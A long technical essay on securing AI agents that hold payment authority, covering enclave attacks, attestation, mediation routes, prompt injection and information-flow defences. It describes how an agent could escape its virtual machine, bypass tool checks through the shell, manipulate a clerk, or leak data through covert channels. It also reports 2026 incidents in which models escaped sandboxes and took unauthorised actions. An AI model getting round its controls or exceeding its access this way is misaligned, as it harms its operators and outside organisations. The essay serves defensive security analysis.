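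Critics reply that confidential computing is sold as protection from the party that runs the server, which has physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways an attacker could get a device installed, including through technicians or contractors with access to the racks, by tampering with a server in transit, and through government orders. The attacker needs physical access only once, because the rest of the attack runs in software. Price is no longer much of an obstacle either. Earlier work put the equipment for watching a memory bus at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000, and the parts for DDRop cost $159. Estimates of how long TEE.fail takes range from three minutes, in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in the Ritual employee's essay.

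The same essay argues that a government is less likely to send a spy with a circuit board than to use investigators, who can order a cloud provider to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. It quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple. She thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the trust boundary entirely, and sees the technology's value in making forced disclosure of customer data too expensive.

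Each side is right about a different kind of server. In a large data centre, a TEE limits who could steal the bank key to people with administrative access who can also handle the hardware. That protection is worthwhile, though incomplete. A TEE helps much less when the operator keeps the server in its own office.

If the bookkeeping firm whose clients don't fully trust it keeps the server in its back room, a dishonest employee could attach a device to it over a weekend, and the clients would still see a valid attestation. They would be safer if the firm rented the TEE from a large cloud provider that has no interest in their invoices. Many cryptocurrency networks had the same problem because they admitted any server with a valid attestation, wherever it was. According to the essay, every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had other admission controls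 or added them.

### What an agent could do with these attacks

An agent in its own virtual machine can't use any of the attacks in the table directly. It would first have to escape and take control of the hypervisor. This is difficult, but flaws that allow it exist. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* describes one from November 2026 in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. On AMD servers configured to let virtual machines run inside other virtual machines, the flaw lets a guest access the host's memory.

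An agent that gained control of the hypervisor could try StackWarp or Skyfall if the server lacked the updates. It would also need to replace the BIOS to use Fabricked, Mior or the Milan attack, which on many servers can be done remotely through the management system. WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop require attaching a device to a memory module, which the agent couldn't do without a human accomplice.

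The company can accidentally make the agent's task much easier by running the agent directly on the host and putting only the executor in a TEE. If the agent then takes over the operating system, it controls the TEE's host. Putting the TEE on a second machine removes that control. Using both a TEE and a separate machine looked like extra caution when the only concern was a dishonest operator, but the attacks of 2026 make it the sensible default for anyone who wants a TEE.

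A stolen attestation key gets around this precaution. An attacker who buys an old server and extracts its key can forge a report and send it to the company's key server, or have the agent send it from inside the company's network. If the key server releases the bank key to anyone whose report passes verification, the attacker doesn't need to control any host the company uses.

Laptops are more exposed than servers. Windows enclaves use virtualisation to keep out even administrators. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes an attack by researchers at the universities of Birmingham and Durham that reads data from these enclaves using administrator rights but no physical access. Microsoft's design assumed that the description stored on each memory module is accurate, but software can rewrite it on several consumer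 models. The researchers estimate that the affected product lines make up more than half of the market for high-performance consumer memory. An agent with administrator rights on the freelancer's laptop could therefore steal a bank key from an enclave there, which is another reason to put the executor on a small rented server.

### Checking firmware versions

A key server can refuse any machine with outdated firmware. This works even against attacks that forge measurements, because AMD ties the signing key to the version. In simplified form, each chip has a secret root seed s₂₅₅, from which it calculates

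sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

for each lower version, where H is a hash function that nobody can run backwards. Firmware of version 10 gets a signing key derived from s₁₀. An attacker who takes over that firmware can calculate s₉ and everything below it, but not s₁₁. If the key server insists on version 11, the attacker can't produce an acceptable signature.

The scheme depends on the secrecy of the root seed. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only extraction of that seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. AMD had protected the fuses containing the seed from being read, but had not properly protected them from being written. Anyone with the seed can sign a report for any firmware version, so verifiers can no longer rely on the version check on Milan.

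AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack begins with a vulnerability it had disclosed in 2021. This is unconvincing. AMD can't change the vulnerable code after manufacture, and the remedy for SEV-SNP customers was to check the firmware version through attestation. Extracting the seed defeats that check. A company that relies on attestation should have its key server refuse all Milan processors.

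Even with newer processors, the company may have to wait for fixes. AMD dated its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall August 12, 2026, but planned to give server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. The attacks became public in the week of November 13. A provider can also take weeks to install an update after receiving it. If the key server requires a version that the provider doesn't yet run, the executor can't get the bank key when it restarts, so it can't pay invoices. When the company has only a few vendors to pay, this delay is usually better than accepting a server with a published flaw.

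Version checks do not protect against an attacker with a device on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an Intel server that had passed every version check.

### Credentials that expire

The company could replace the permanent bank key with one that expires after an hour. This helps when an attacker can't use the key right away, for example when they record encrypted memory on Monday and extract the key on Friday. It also limits the damage from a theft that nobody notices.

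A short-lived credential does little against a quick attacker, since a program can empty an account in seconds. It also doesn't stop an impostor with a stolen attestation key, who can request a new credential whenever the old one expires. A credential that is limited in amount as well as time is much better. If the company's ledger issued a token that the bank would accept for one payment of $180 to one named vendor, a thief who stole the token could at most trigger that payment. The ledger would have to check the vendor and the total before issuing each token, so it would take over most of the executor's job.

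### Proving where the machine is

An attestation report identifies the processor and the software but not where the processor is located. The essay on permissionless TEEs notes that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and anyone can run it on a TDX server at home. When the essay was written, the resulting report looked exactly like one from a Google data centre.

The simplest remedy is a list of permitted processors. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific chips they know are in a secure place. A company with one executor on its own server could easily keep such a list, and a forged report from a criminal's server would then fail. In a rented cloud, the list is harder to maintain because a virtual machine may start on a different processor each time.

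*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general solution that uses a second chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM records which software a computer started with and signs that record. In a cloud, the provider can issue the certificate for the TPM's key.

1. The executor obtains its usual report from the TEE.
2. It also obtains a signed record from the TPM, with a certificate that leads back to the cloud provider.
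3. The key server checks both signatures, then compares the measurements that the two records have in common. If they match, it accepts that both came from the same machine.

The comparison is meant to stop an attacker from combining a report from a server at home with a TPM record from a rented machine. Rezabek and colleagues prove in a formal model that their protocol resists this attack even if the host's software is malicious. They built a prototype with Intel TDX on Google's cloud. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers that record software loaded after launch.

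This design explicitly puts the data centre back into the trusted computing base. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose more from a scandal than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. That is probably true when $500 a day in invoices is at stake. The argument is weaker for a bribed technician, who doesn't bear the provider's losses, and it doesn't apply to a government order.

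Few companies can use such proofs yet. An alliance also called Proof of Cloud keeps a register of processors, but according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, only its lowest level is in operation. At that level, people verify each machine individually. Intel has specified how operators can sign a statement that they control a given processor, but it hadn't released the tools when the essay appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Attestations from Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro already include the provider's signature.

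One reader asked whether the essay's advice was simply to trust Google, Microsoft or Amazon. For protection against physical attacks, it is. The invoice company can limit what it could lose if that trust is misplaced by asking the bank to enforce the $500 limit and the vendor list in the bank's own systems, where a stolen key or a forged attestation can't change them.

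## Third disagreement: whether every effect passes through the executor

Even if the processor's protections hold and the executor's code is correct, money can leave the company without going through the executor. Suppose a clerk saved the company's card number in a vendor's web shop that the agent can reach. If the agent buys something there, the executor never receives a proposal for the purchase, so it can't block it.

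Neither a TEE nor a proof rules this out. The theorem for an executor in a TEE is that the orders it signs in one day total at most 50,000 cents. The company wants something else, which is that at most $500 a day leaves its account. To get from one to the other, it needs another premise:

*Every payment that leaves the account is one that the executor signed.*

The executor's code can't guarantee complete mediation, which means that every effect passes through the executor. Complete mediation is a property of the whole deployment. It depends on how the bank has set up the account, what the agent's server can reach, which passwords are in the mailbox and what the clerks do, so a company can lose it without changing the executor. Attestation doesn't establish it either, because a report that identifies the program in one protected machine is just as valid when the agent has another way to pay.

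Engineers who accept this still disagree about the remedy. Some try to close every path out of the workload except the one to the executor. Others worry less about paths and make sure that only the executor holds working credentials.

### Five kinds of route

| Route | Example at the invoice company | Does it help that only the executor holds the bank key? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials already in the agent's environment | A card number in an old email | No |
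| Network or device access outside the executor | The agent's server can connect to the bank directly | Yes, because the bank refuses orders without the key |
| Effects that need no credential | A supplier's web form that accepts orders on account from anyone who enters the company's customer number | No |
| Other agents and people who act on the agent's output | A clerk pays an invoice because the agent marked it urgent | No |
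| Covert channels | The agent signals a customer's details through the timing of its requests | No |

Credentials accumulate on any machine where people and agents work. They can be in saved browser sessions, configuration files and old messages, and the agent has to read some of these to do its job.

If the agent is allowed to use an internal service that can reach the internet, it may be able to reach the internet through that service. The firewall rules for the agent's own server would still look correct.

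A company that lists its keys won't find the effects that need no key, such as submitting the web form in the table or deleting files on the agent's own disk.

When the agent's output persuades a clerk or another agent, the harmful request comes from a party with real authority. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The attacker tricks it into using authority that the attacker lacks.

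### The argument from credential custody

Supporters of withholding credentials can state their case in three premises. Let k be the bank key.

1. The bank carries out a payment only if the order has a valid signature made with k.
2. Only the executor can sign with k.
3. The executor signs an order only if the policy allows it.

It follows that a payment happens only if the policy allowed it. None of the premises concerns the network, so the conclusion holds even if the agent controls its own kernel and has unrestricted internet access. The company doesn't have to find every path between the agent and the bank, which is a large advantage because it could never be sure it had found them all. A proof of the executor's code supports the premise about the policy, and a TEE or a separate machine supports the premise that nobody else can sign. The premise about the bank depends on the bank's own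 systems.

The argument works in the case it was designed for, where the invoice agent connects to the bank and sends its own order for $5,000. The bank refuses that order. The argument does not cover payments that can be made without k.

A second payment account is the simplest example. The company may also have a card, a balance with an online payment service, or credit with a supplier, each with its own credential. The argument covers only one account, but the owner cares about all the company's money.

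There may also be other ways to pay from the same account. If the bank lets a clerk pay through its website with a password, an agent that finds the password can pay without k. Direct debits need no order from the company, because the vendor collects the money. The agent could authorize them by accepting the terms of a subscription.

Someone may also be able to get a new key. Many services email a recovery link to customers who have lost access, and the invoice agent reads the company's email. If the bank sends such links to that mailbox, the agent could obtain its own credential even while k stays inside the TEE. The company therefore has to control who can issue or reset keys, as well as who holds them.

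The clerk is the hardest case. Suppose the agent writes to the clerk, "The payment system is down and this vendor will cut us off tonight. Please pay the attached $5,000 invoice by hand." The clerk, who has a valid login, pays it. In effect, the clerk is a second executor with a looser policy. The company can't take away the login, because somebody has to pay the invoices that exceed the agent's limit.

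It could guarantee only that at most $500 a day leaves the account without a person's decision, and make that decision harder to manipulate. The clerk could compare each invoice with a copy from the vendor, on a screen the agent can't write to, and the bank could require a second person to approve large payments.

The company can also make the premise about the bank easier to satisfy by opening a separate account for the agent, with no card, no direct debits and no website login. If the account has no overdraft and the company tops up its balance to $500 each morning, the company can lose at most $500 a day through an overlooked route into that account. The company's other accounts would still need the same scrutiny.

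### What three coding agents enforce

Widely used coding agents normally edit files and run commands with the developer's own authority, and no separate executor holds the keys. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked in current agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They judged that 11 exist with essentially the same meaning, 26 exist in a degraded form, and 65 are missing. In the degraded cases, the protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another path bypasses.

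Most of these judgements come from documentation, source code and earlier papers. The researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Sixteen results matched their analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a verdict from missing to degraded.

Their main conclusion about mediation is that the checks are in individual tools, not around the whole process. Li and colleagues write that a check outside the model "is non-bypassable only for the path it covers". After its file tool refuses a write, the agent can make the same write through the shell. The built-in tools for fetching web pages in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the destination, but shell commands can reach the same address unchecked.

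An agent can bypass such a check even without an attacker. In all five runs with a real model, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after its file tool had rejected the write. The agent was presumably trying to finish its task. Delegating to a subagent doesn't narrow write access either. In all 45 runs that tested this, a subagent could write outside the permitted directory exactly when its parent could.

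Claude Code and Codex CLI can each use a language model as a monitor to approve actions. When the researchers made this monitor fail in five different ways, both products blocked the action every time. But the monitor reads text that the agent wrote, and that text could lead it to approve an action it should block. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

The clearest failures in these tests occurred in a mode that turns off the usual restrictions. In normal modes, Codex CLI adds a sandbox enforced by the kernel, and Claude Code asks the user for approval. All the runs with a real model used the same model, and all the products ran without their interactive interface. Five results out of five are also compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The tests are good evidence that a check on one tool doesn't control the others, but they don't test the custody argument, because these agents had the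 user's authority from the start.

The same gap can exist inside a single tool. Zou and colleagues note that many defences inspect a tool's parameters but don't control what the tool does next, so a program the tool starts can go beyond what the check approved. They propose tracking every such program with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checking programs inside the kernel. This would cover more of the ways a tool can act, but it would depend on the kernel being sound. Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier work that found logic bugs in the part of Linux that vets eBPF programs.

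### The incidents of 2026

Developers reported several cases in 2026 in which agents acted outside their intended limits.

- According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an internal model got around its sandbox and published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only internally.
- OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in internal cybersecurity tests circumvented their isolation from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
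- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models reached the internet through a path that a misconfiguration had left open, and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.
- Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.
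- In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

The total number of incidents is in dispute. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state's complaint counts 27 incidents OpenAI had made public and alleges more than 80 in total. No court has tested the allegations, and the larger figure doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded.

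A hardware-isolated executor would probably have stopped the unwanted publication if it had held the only login for the website and the model's only connection had run through it. The model would then have had to propose the upload to the executor, and a policy of posting only internally would have blocked it. An ordinary second machine with the same setup could also have blocked the upload.

An executor protected by a TEE would have helped only partly in the Hugging Face case. The agents took over infrastructure around them, so they might also have compromised an executor running there, and a TEE's protection from the host is most useful in that situation. However, OpenAI says the agents exploited shared infrastructure. If the executor's policy had let them use a shared service, the executor would have passed on requests that looked legitimate, and a flaw in the service could still have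 given the agents wider access. Having the executor hold OpenAI's own keys also couldn't have protected Hugging Face, because an executor can't withhold a credential it never controlled.

In the three incidents with an open path, an executor in a TEE would have made no difference by itself, since the traffic would have gone around it. A design in which the agent's machine has no network connection of its own would have closed the path. A careful check of the network beforehand would also have closed it, with much less work. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

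Isolation wouldn't have addressed the test in which the model was deliberately given internet access, because the question there was what it should be allowed to do with that access. If the agent had run the email scripts, an executor that held the mail account's credentials and checked every recipient could have blocked the copies.

### How Airlock narrows the routes

Airlock tries to close every path. It sends the agent's file and network traffic through the supervisor's machine. A virtual machine can also normally request services by calling its hypervisor directly, but Airlock keeps these calls from reaching the host's hypervisor.

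Airlock's attestation report covers its restrictions on shared memory, so it supports a part of the premise that ordinary attestation does not cover. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a website that checks whether a booking request comes from an agent confined by a known policy. If the bank refused every order that lacked such evidence, an agent that bypassed the executor to reach the bank would gain little. No bank is known to do this, and the clerk's login would need a separate rule.

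Airlock still leaves covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For instance, a program can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can read the changes as a message. Butler Lampson distinguished covert channels from legitimate ones in 1973, when he described the underlying difficulty as the confinement problem. The problem is how to let a program work on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone but its caller.

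The Airlock paper acknowledges several such channels between the agent and a colluding host. The agent could use performance counters, the processor's internal state, competition for shared resources, or the values and timing of its accesses to virtual devices. With the current design of Arm's interrupt controller, the host can also see that a notification is passing between the two machines, but not what it means. According to the paper, a newer version of the controller should hide this.

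These channels matter less than they seem to for the $500 limit, because they carry information, not money, and the agent has no bank key to leak. They matter much more if the company also wants to keep its email private or runs several agents that aren't supposed to coordinate.

Closing them all wouldn't be enough for privacy, because permitted payments can also carry a message. Suppose a listed vendor is an accomplice. A payment of any amount from 1 to 50,000 cents can carry log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. Ten payments that stay within the day's limit can take about 2¹³⁴ different forms, enough to send a 128-bit secret from the mailbox in one day. The executor would correctly approve all ten. In Lampson's similar example of a legitimate channel, a program encodes data in the bill for its services.

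The company can reduce this leak by paying only the exact amount of an invoice that the vendor has submitted. The agent can then choose only which invoices to pay, in what order and when. If the executor also pays all approved invoices together at a fixed hour, in order of invoice number, the agent can convey about one bit per invoice each day.

### What an audit of mediation would have to check

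An auditor should start from the account and work back to the agent, because starting from the agent's tools reveals only the routes the developers already know. The bank can list every way to take money out of the account, including keys, logins, cards and direct debits. For each one, the auditor needs to know who can use it and who can issue or reset the credential.

The next step is to compare several months of payments with the executor's log. Any payment missing from the log bypassed the executor. The log has to come from the executor because an agent's own records are poor evidence. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when run without the usual restrictions.

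This comparison reveals only the routes somebody has already used. To find the others, the company could suspend the executor's key for an afternoon and give testers full control of the agent's server, including its kernel. The testers would search it for credentials, try every network connection, and try to spend a small amount of the company's money. They would also have to check what each permitted service could do on the agent's behalf.

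Watching the agent do ordinary work is a weak substitute. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six, about one in 23,500, were part of the three incidents. A company that had watched a thousand of those runs would probably have seen nothing wrong.

The auditor also has to list the people and other agents that act on what the agent writes, and should record what each can pay for or change. The auditor could send a few fake urgent invoices to see whether clerks check with the vendor before they pay. For covert channels, the auditor can only estimate how much information could leak in a day and ask whether the company can accept that.

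Someone has to be responsible for acting on the test results. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the July breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's own technical report. The company running the agent should repeat the tests whenever it installs a tool, opens a network connection or creates a login. It can also check the account against the executor's log every evening, which takes a few minutes and would reveal most unapproved payments within a day.

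## Fourth disagreement: harm done through permitted actions

An evening check of the account against the executor's log won't reveal a bad payment that the executor approved. Suppose a listed vendor emails a $480 invoice for work it never did, on a day when no other payment has gone out. The agent proposes the payment. The account is on the list, the amount is positive and the day's total is below $500, so the executor signs the order and the bank pays.

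Shrinking the TCB cannot prevent this, because an intact executor carries out whatever its policy permits. The $500 limit caps only the daily loss, so a vendor who did this undetected on each of 250 working days would collect $120,000. A sceptic can therefore argue that TEEs, proofs and second machines all address the smaller risk.

### The confused deputy

The term confused deputy comes from a story Norm Hardy told in 1988 about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. That user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

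The executor is in a similar position. It holds the company's authority to pay, and the proposals it receives contain an account and an amount but no record of who wanted the payment. If a sentence in the vendor's email led the agent to propose the payment, the vendor has in effect used the company's authority.

Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry its own authority, so that the compiler would have written the output with the user's rights. This is harder to apply to invoices, because a vendor is entitled to request payment but has no right to take the company's money, and the agent's job is to act on such requests.

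### Four causes of one bad payment

The confused deputy explains only some bad payments. The same $480 can leave the account for four different reasons, and they need different remedies.

| Cause | How it happens | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Text in the email persuades the agent to skip its usual comparison with the purchase order | An executor that makes the comparison itself |
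| Missing or wrong rule | Nobody ever required a purchase order | A better policy |
| False data from a trusted source | A warehouse worker records a delivery that never came | A second, independent record |
| Allowed steps that are harmful together | The vendor bills one job twice, on different days | A record of which orders the company has paid |

Better models reduce the first cause but don't remove it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks, in which all 13 frontier models obeyed injected instructions, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

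A wrong rule can be hard to notice because each rule may look sensible by itself. For example, GitHub Copilot's agent mode asked the user to confirm terminal commands but could edit project files without asking, including the file with the setting that turned the confirmations off. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes how text planted in a source file could make the agent change that setting and then run a command. The policy permitted the change and, once it was made, the command too. Microsoft's editor now asks the user before an agent edits such settings. For the invoice company, the equivalent mistake would be to keep the vendor list in a folder where the agent can write. A proof wouldn't reveal this mistake, since even *Agenra*'s theorems assume a correct description of the tools.

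### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys an injection

Defining exactly what an injection adds requires a standard for what the agent should have done. Banning all influence from untrusted text would be too strict, because a useful agent pays the amount stated on an invoice. A written list of permitted influences would need updating for every task.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines an agent's security by comparing it with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model reads untrusted content only as data and never follows instructions in it. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent.

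Each run τ of an agent has secrets Sec(τ), attacker inputs Act(τ) and attacker observations Obs(τ). Two runs form a leak if Act(τ₁) = Act(τ₂) but Obs(τ₁) ≠ Obs(τ₂), so the attacker can tell the two sets of secrets apart. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every leak τ₁, τ₂, the reference agent has a leak with the same two sets of secrets, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs. The attacker's inputs to the reference agent may differ from those to the real agent.

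Leaky Summariser is an example of an insecure agent. Alice asks it to summarise an email. It looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task doesn't need. The email contains an instruction to send the account number out in a web request, and the agent obeys. The reference agent never makes a web request for this task, so no email could make it reveal the number.

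In the secure version, Fenced Summariser, the monitor withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The model may still attempt the request, but the monitor blocks it. Dongol proves that this kind of fence works for every plan, provided that the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call and never restores any of them. The proof also assumes that each injection is a single call and that the schedule on which the model follows injections doesn't depend on the secrets.

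Leaky Summariser also shows how allowed steps can combine to cause harm. It would be secure with either the inbox tool or the web tool alone, but with both it leaks. A company therefore can't establish that its agent is safe by approving tools one at a time.

### Which injected payments count

Preventing leaks does not stop an attacker from causing a payment, so Dongol adds relative integrity. This requires that any sequence of trusted inputs and effects an attacker can cause in the real agent could also occur in the reference agent, given the same trusted inputs and some choice of untrusted content.

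Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the email says "also pay Mallory £1000" and the agent obeys, the property fails, because no invoice makes the reference agent make two payments. If the email says to change the payee to Mallory and the agent obeys, the property holds, because the attacker could have achieved the same thing by writing Mallory's name in the payee field.

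By this standard, the false $480 invoice isn't an attack on the agent, because the reference agent would also read it and pay it. Dongol acknowledges that a weakness shared with the reference agent doesn't count, and says the remedy is to change the plan. This division of labour is sensible, but the definition excludes the invoice company's most likely loss.

The two papers apply these tests to small models of common defences. In this table, a leak or action is "new" if the reference agent couldn't produce it.

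| Defence | New leaks | New actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Possible | Possible |
| Withdraw risky tools before or at the first untrusted read | Prevented | Prevented |
| Withdraw them after the agent has also read a secret | Possible | Possible |
| Allow only listed arguments | Prevented | Possible |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model to ignore instructions in it | Possible | Possible |
| Give untrusted text to a separate model without tools | Possible | Prevented |
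| The same, with tags that stop private data from leaving | Prevented | Prevented |
| The user approves the next use of a tool | Possible | Possible |
| The user approves one exact call | Prevented | Prevented |

Some of the favourable verdicts cover only the modelled attack. For instance, the allow-list can still leak information to someone who observes whether a permitted request was sent, and approval of an exact call can reveal information through timing. The proof for exact calls also assumes that the model eventually stops obeying the injection.

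The allow-list row is closest to the invoice executor. In a banking example, a list of known payees stops an injected payment to a stranger but not a second payment to a vendor on the list. The $500 daily limit then caps the damage, but it also lets the attacker block payments to honest vendors, because a false invoice for $480 leaves only $20 for them that day.

A fence would prevent the second payment by withdrawing the payment tool once the agent had read the email, but the agent then couldn't pay the legitimate bill either. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the tool as well, so even a monitor that refused every action would satisfy it.

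The proof assistant Isabelle checked these verdicts, so the main doubt is how well the formal models describe real agents. The models cover agents that fix a plan before they read anything untrusted. Many current agents choose each step as they go, so they have no fixed plan and therefore no reference agent. The theorems also require every call to pass through the monitor, and a company has to establish that separately.

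### What a refusal reveals

A policy can leak information even when it correctly blocks an action. If the executor returns "not on the vendor list", the agent learns that the company doesn't pay that recipient, and "daily limit reached" reveals something about the day's spending. The agent may then include this information in a message that the policy allows.

*Causality Laundering* treats such leaks as a class. Systems that track data from one call to the next usually miss them, because a refused call returns no data to track. The paper's monitor, ARM, records each refusal as an event and links it to the next tool call. It blocks any call linked to an earlier refusal.

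The evidence for this method is thin. ARM blocked the attacks in three constructed scenarios, only one of which involved a refusal. A simpler version that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier missed all three. The paper reports no false-alarm rate, and the rule seems likely to cause many false alarms, since an honest agent that receives a refusal will normally try something else. The published algorithm also appears to treat the second refusal as a new event, so it would also block the call after that. The algorithm could still miss a leak that the agent delays by several steps.

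A simpler option for the invoice company is to have the executor give the same reply to every refused proposal and keep the reason in a log for the staff. This would make it harder for the agent to correct honest mistakes, as error messages seemed to help agents recover in Omega's tests. A uniform refusal still reveals that the policy blocked the proposal, so the company should also limit how many refused proposals the agent can make in a day.

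Dongol proves a compatible result. The design with a separate model and tags is secure only while the attacker can't see the refused requests.

### CaMeL and Fides

Information-flow control supplies the record that the executor's proposals lack, namely where each value came from. Two well-known designs apply it to agents.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL as dividing the work between two language models. CaMeL would handle the request to pay Bob's invoice roughly as follows.

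1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the account and amount, and makes one payment.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the email to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return the values requested.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

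The planning model never receives the email, so nothing in the email can add a second payment to the program. But the amount still comes from the email. CaMeL pays the false $480 if the policy accepts amounts from a vendor's email, and it also blocks the legitimate invoices if the policy rejects them.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, which labels data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U) and treats anything derived from both as untrusted (T ⊔ U = U). The planner can keep its own label at T by storing untrusted results in variables it can't read. It can open a variable when it needs to, but its label then drops to U. A typical policy permits a consequential action only if the planner's label is still T when it decides to act. Fides can also track who may read each piece of data and block sending it to anyone else.

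*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds that four such systems fail to stop, or treat as out of scope, largely the same few AgentDojo attacks. In one, the agent only quotes a hotel review word for word. In another, a document directs a payment, which CaMeL places outside its threat model. The paper suggests that these cases reflect a limit of information-flow control itself rather than a flaw in one design. A label on a payment records where the amount came from, but this doesn't show whether the vendor did the work.

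### Protection and lost tasks

Both designs block nearly all the injected instructions in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues report that Fides stopped every attack when it had suitable policies. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL.

False data is harder to stop than injected commands. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant misleading facts. They succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal mode and never against its strict mode, which also tracks how a value influences the program's choices. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real deployments than for a benchmark.

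Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest. In the *SecureClaw* test, however, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reran CaMeL and found that its policy checks blocked every attack but caused task completion to collapse. Both reruns come from papers that promote a rival design, and *SecureClaw* ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have lowered its score. Still, two reruns with similar results make it unlikely that the loss is small in every setting.

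Costa and colleagues report that Fides completes 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 than a basic planner under policy enforcement. Because the baseline also enforces a policy, these gains don't show how much enforcement itself reduces task completion. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put that reduction at up to 30% fewer completed tasks on AgentDojo for defences of this type.

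They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it requires the protected agent to finish without help, while the unprotected agent takes risky actions that a careful company would require someone to approve. If both agents could ask a person, the gap would shrink.

The designs also differ in token use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts them to agents that operate a screen. In that setting, CaMeL added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, and Fides added 29.6 times because it calls the planner again at every step.

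These designs also add to what the company must trust. CaMeL adds an interpreter for a subset of Python, which *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) contrasts with its own, simpler structure. Both CaMeL and Fides need correct labels on every source of data. Kolluri and colleagues state that the user, the planning model and the tools are all trusted. An attacker who replaced the planning model could have it propose a bad payment in a fully trusted context. The labels would not block that payment, though the $500 limit would still apply.

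### Narrower rules

For a false invoice, ordinary accounting offers a better remedy than labels. The executor could require each proposal to name a purchase order o, and pay amount x to account a only if

a = account(o), x = price(o), received(o) and not paid(o).

The executor then rejects the false $480 invoice unless an unpaid order for exactly $480 exists and somebody has recorded the work as done. An injected sentence can't change this, because the executor no longer relies on the agent's judgement. The paid(o) condition also stops the vendor from being paid twice for the same job.

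The rule also blocks legitimate bills that have no order, such as those for electricity or emergency repairs, so a person has to handle them. *Bounded Agents*, which narrows what each agent may do when one delegates work to another, reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in interactive use on AgentDojo. The effect on the invoice company would depend on how many of its bills follow an order.

The TCB also grows to include the database of orders, the program that reads it, the staff who enter orders and the warehouse worker who confirms deliveries. If that worker colludes with the vendor, the executor will pay the false invoice because every condition is satisfied. The company can require different people to place an order and to confirm it, which is an old defence against fraud and needs no special hardware.

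### Asking a person

Human approval can catch mistakes that no rule covers, but it takes time. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without looking, and that attackers can manipulate the person as well as the agent.

Labels can reduce approval requests, because the agent has to ask only about actions that the policy can't clear. Kolluri and colleagues found that basic information-flow control reduced the approvals needed on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. Compared with Fides, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals, and it completed up to 9% more tasks when it couldn't ask for approval.

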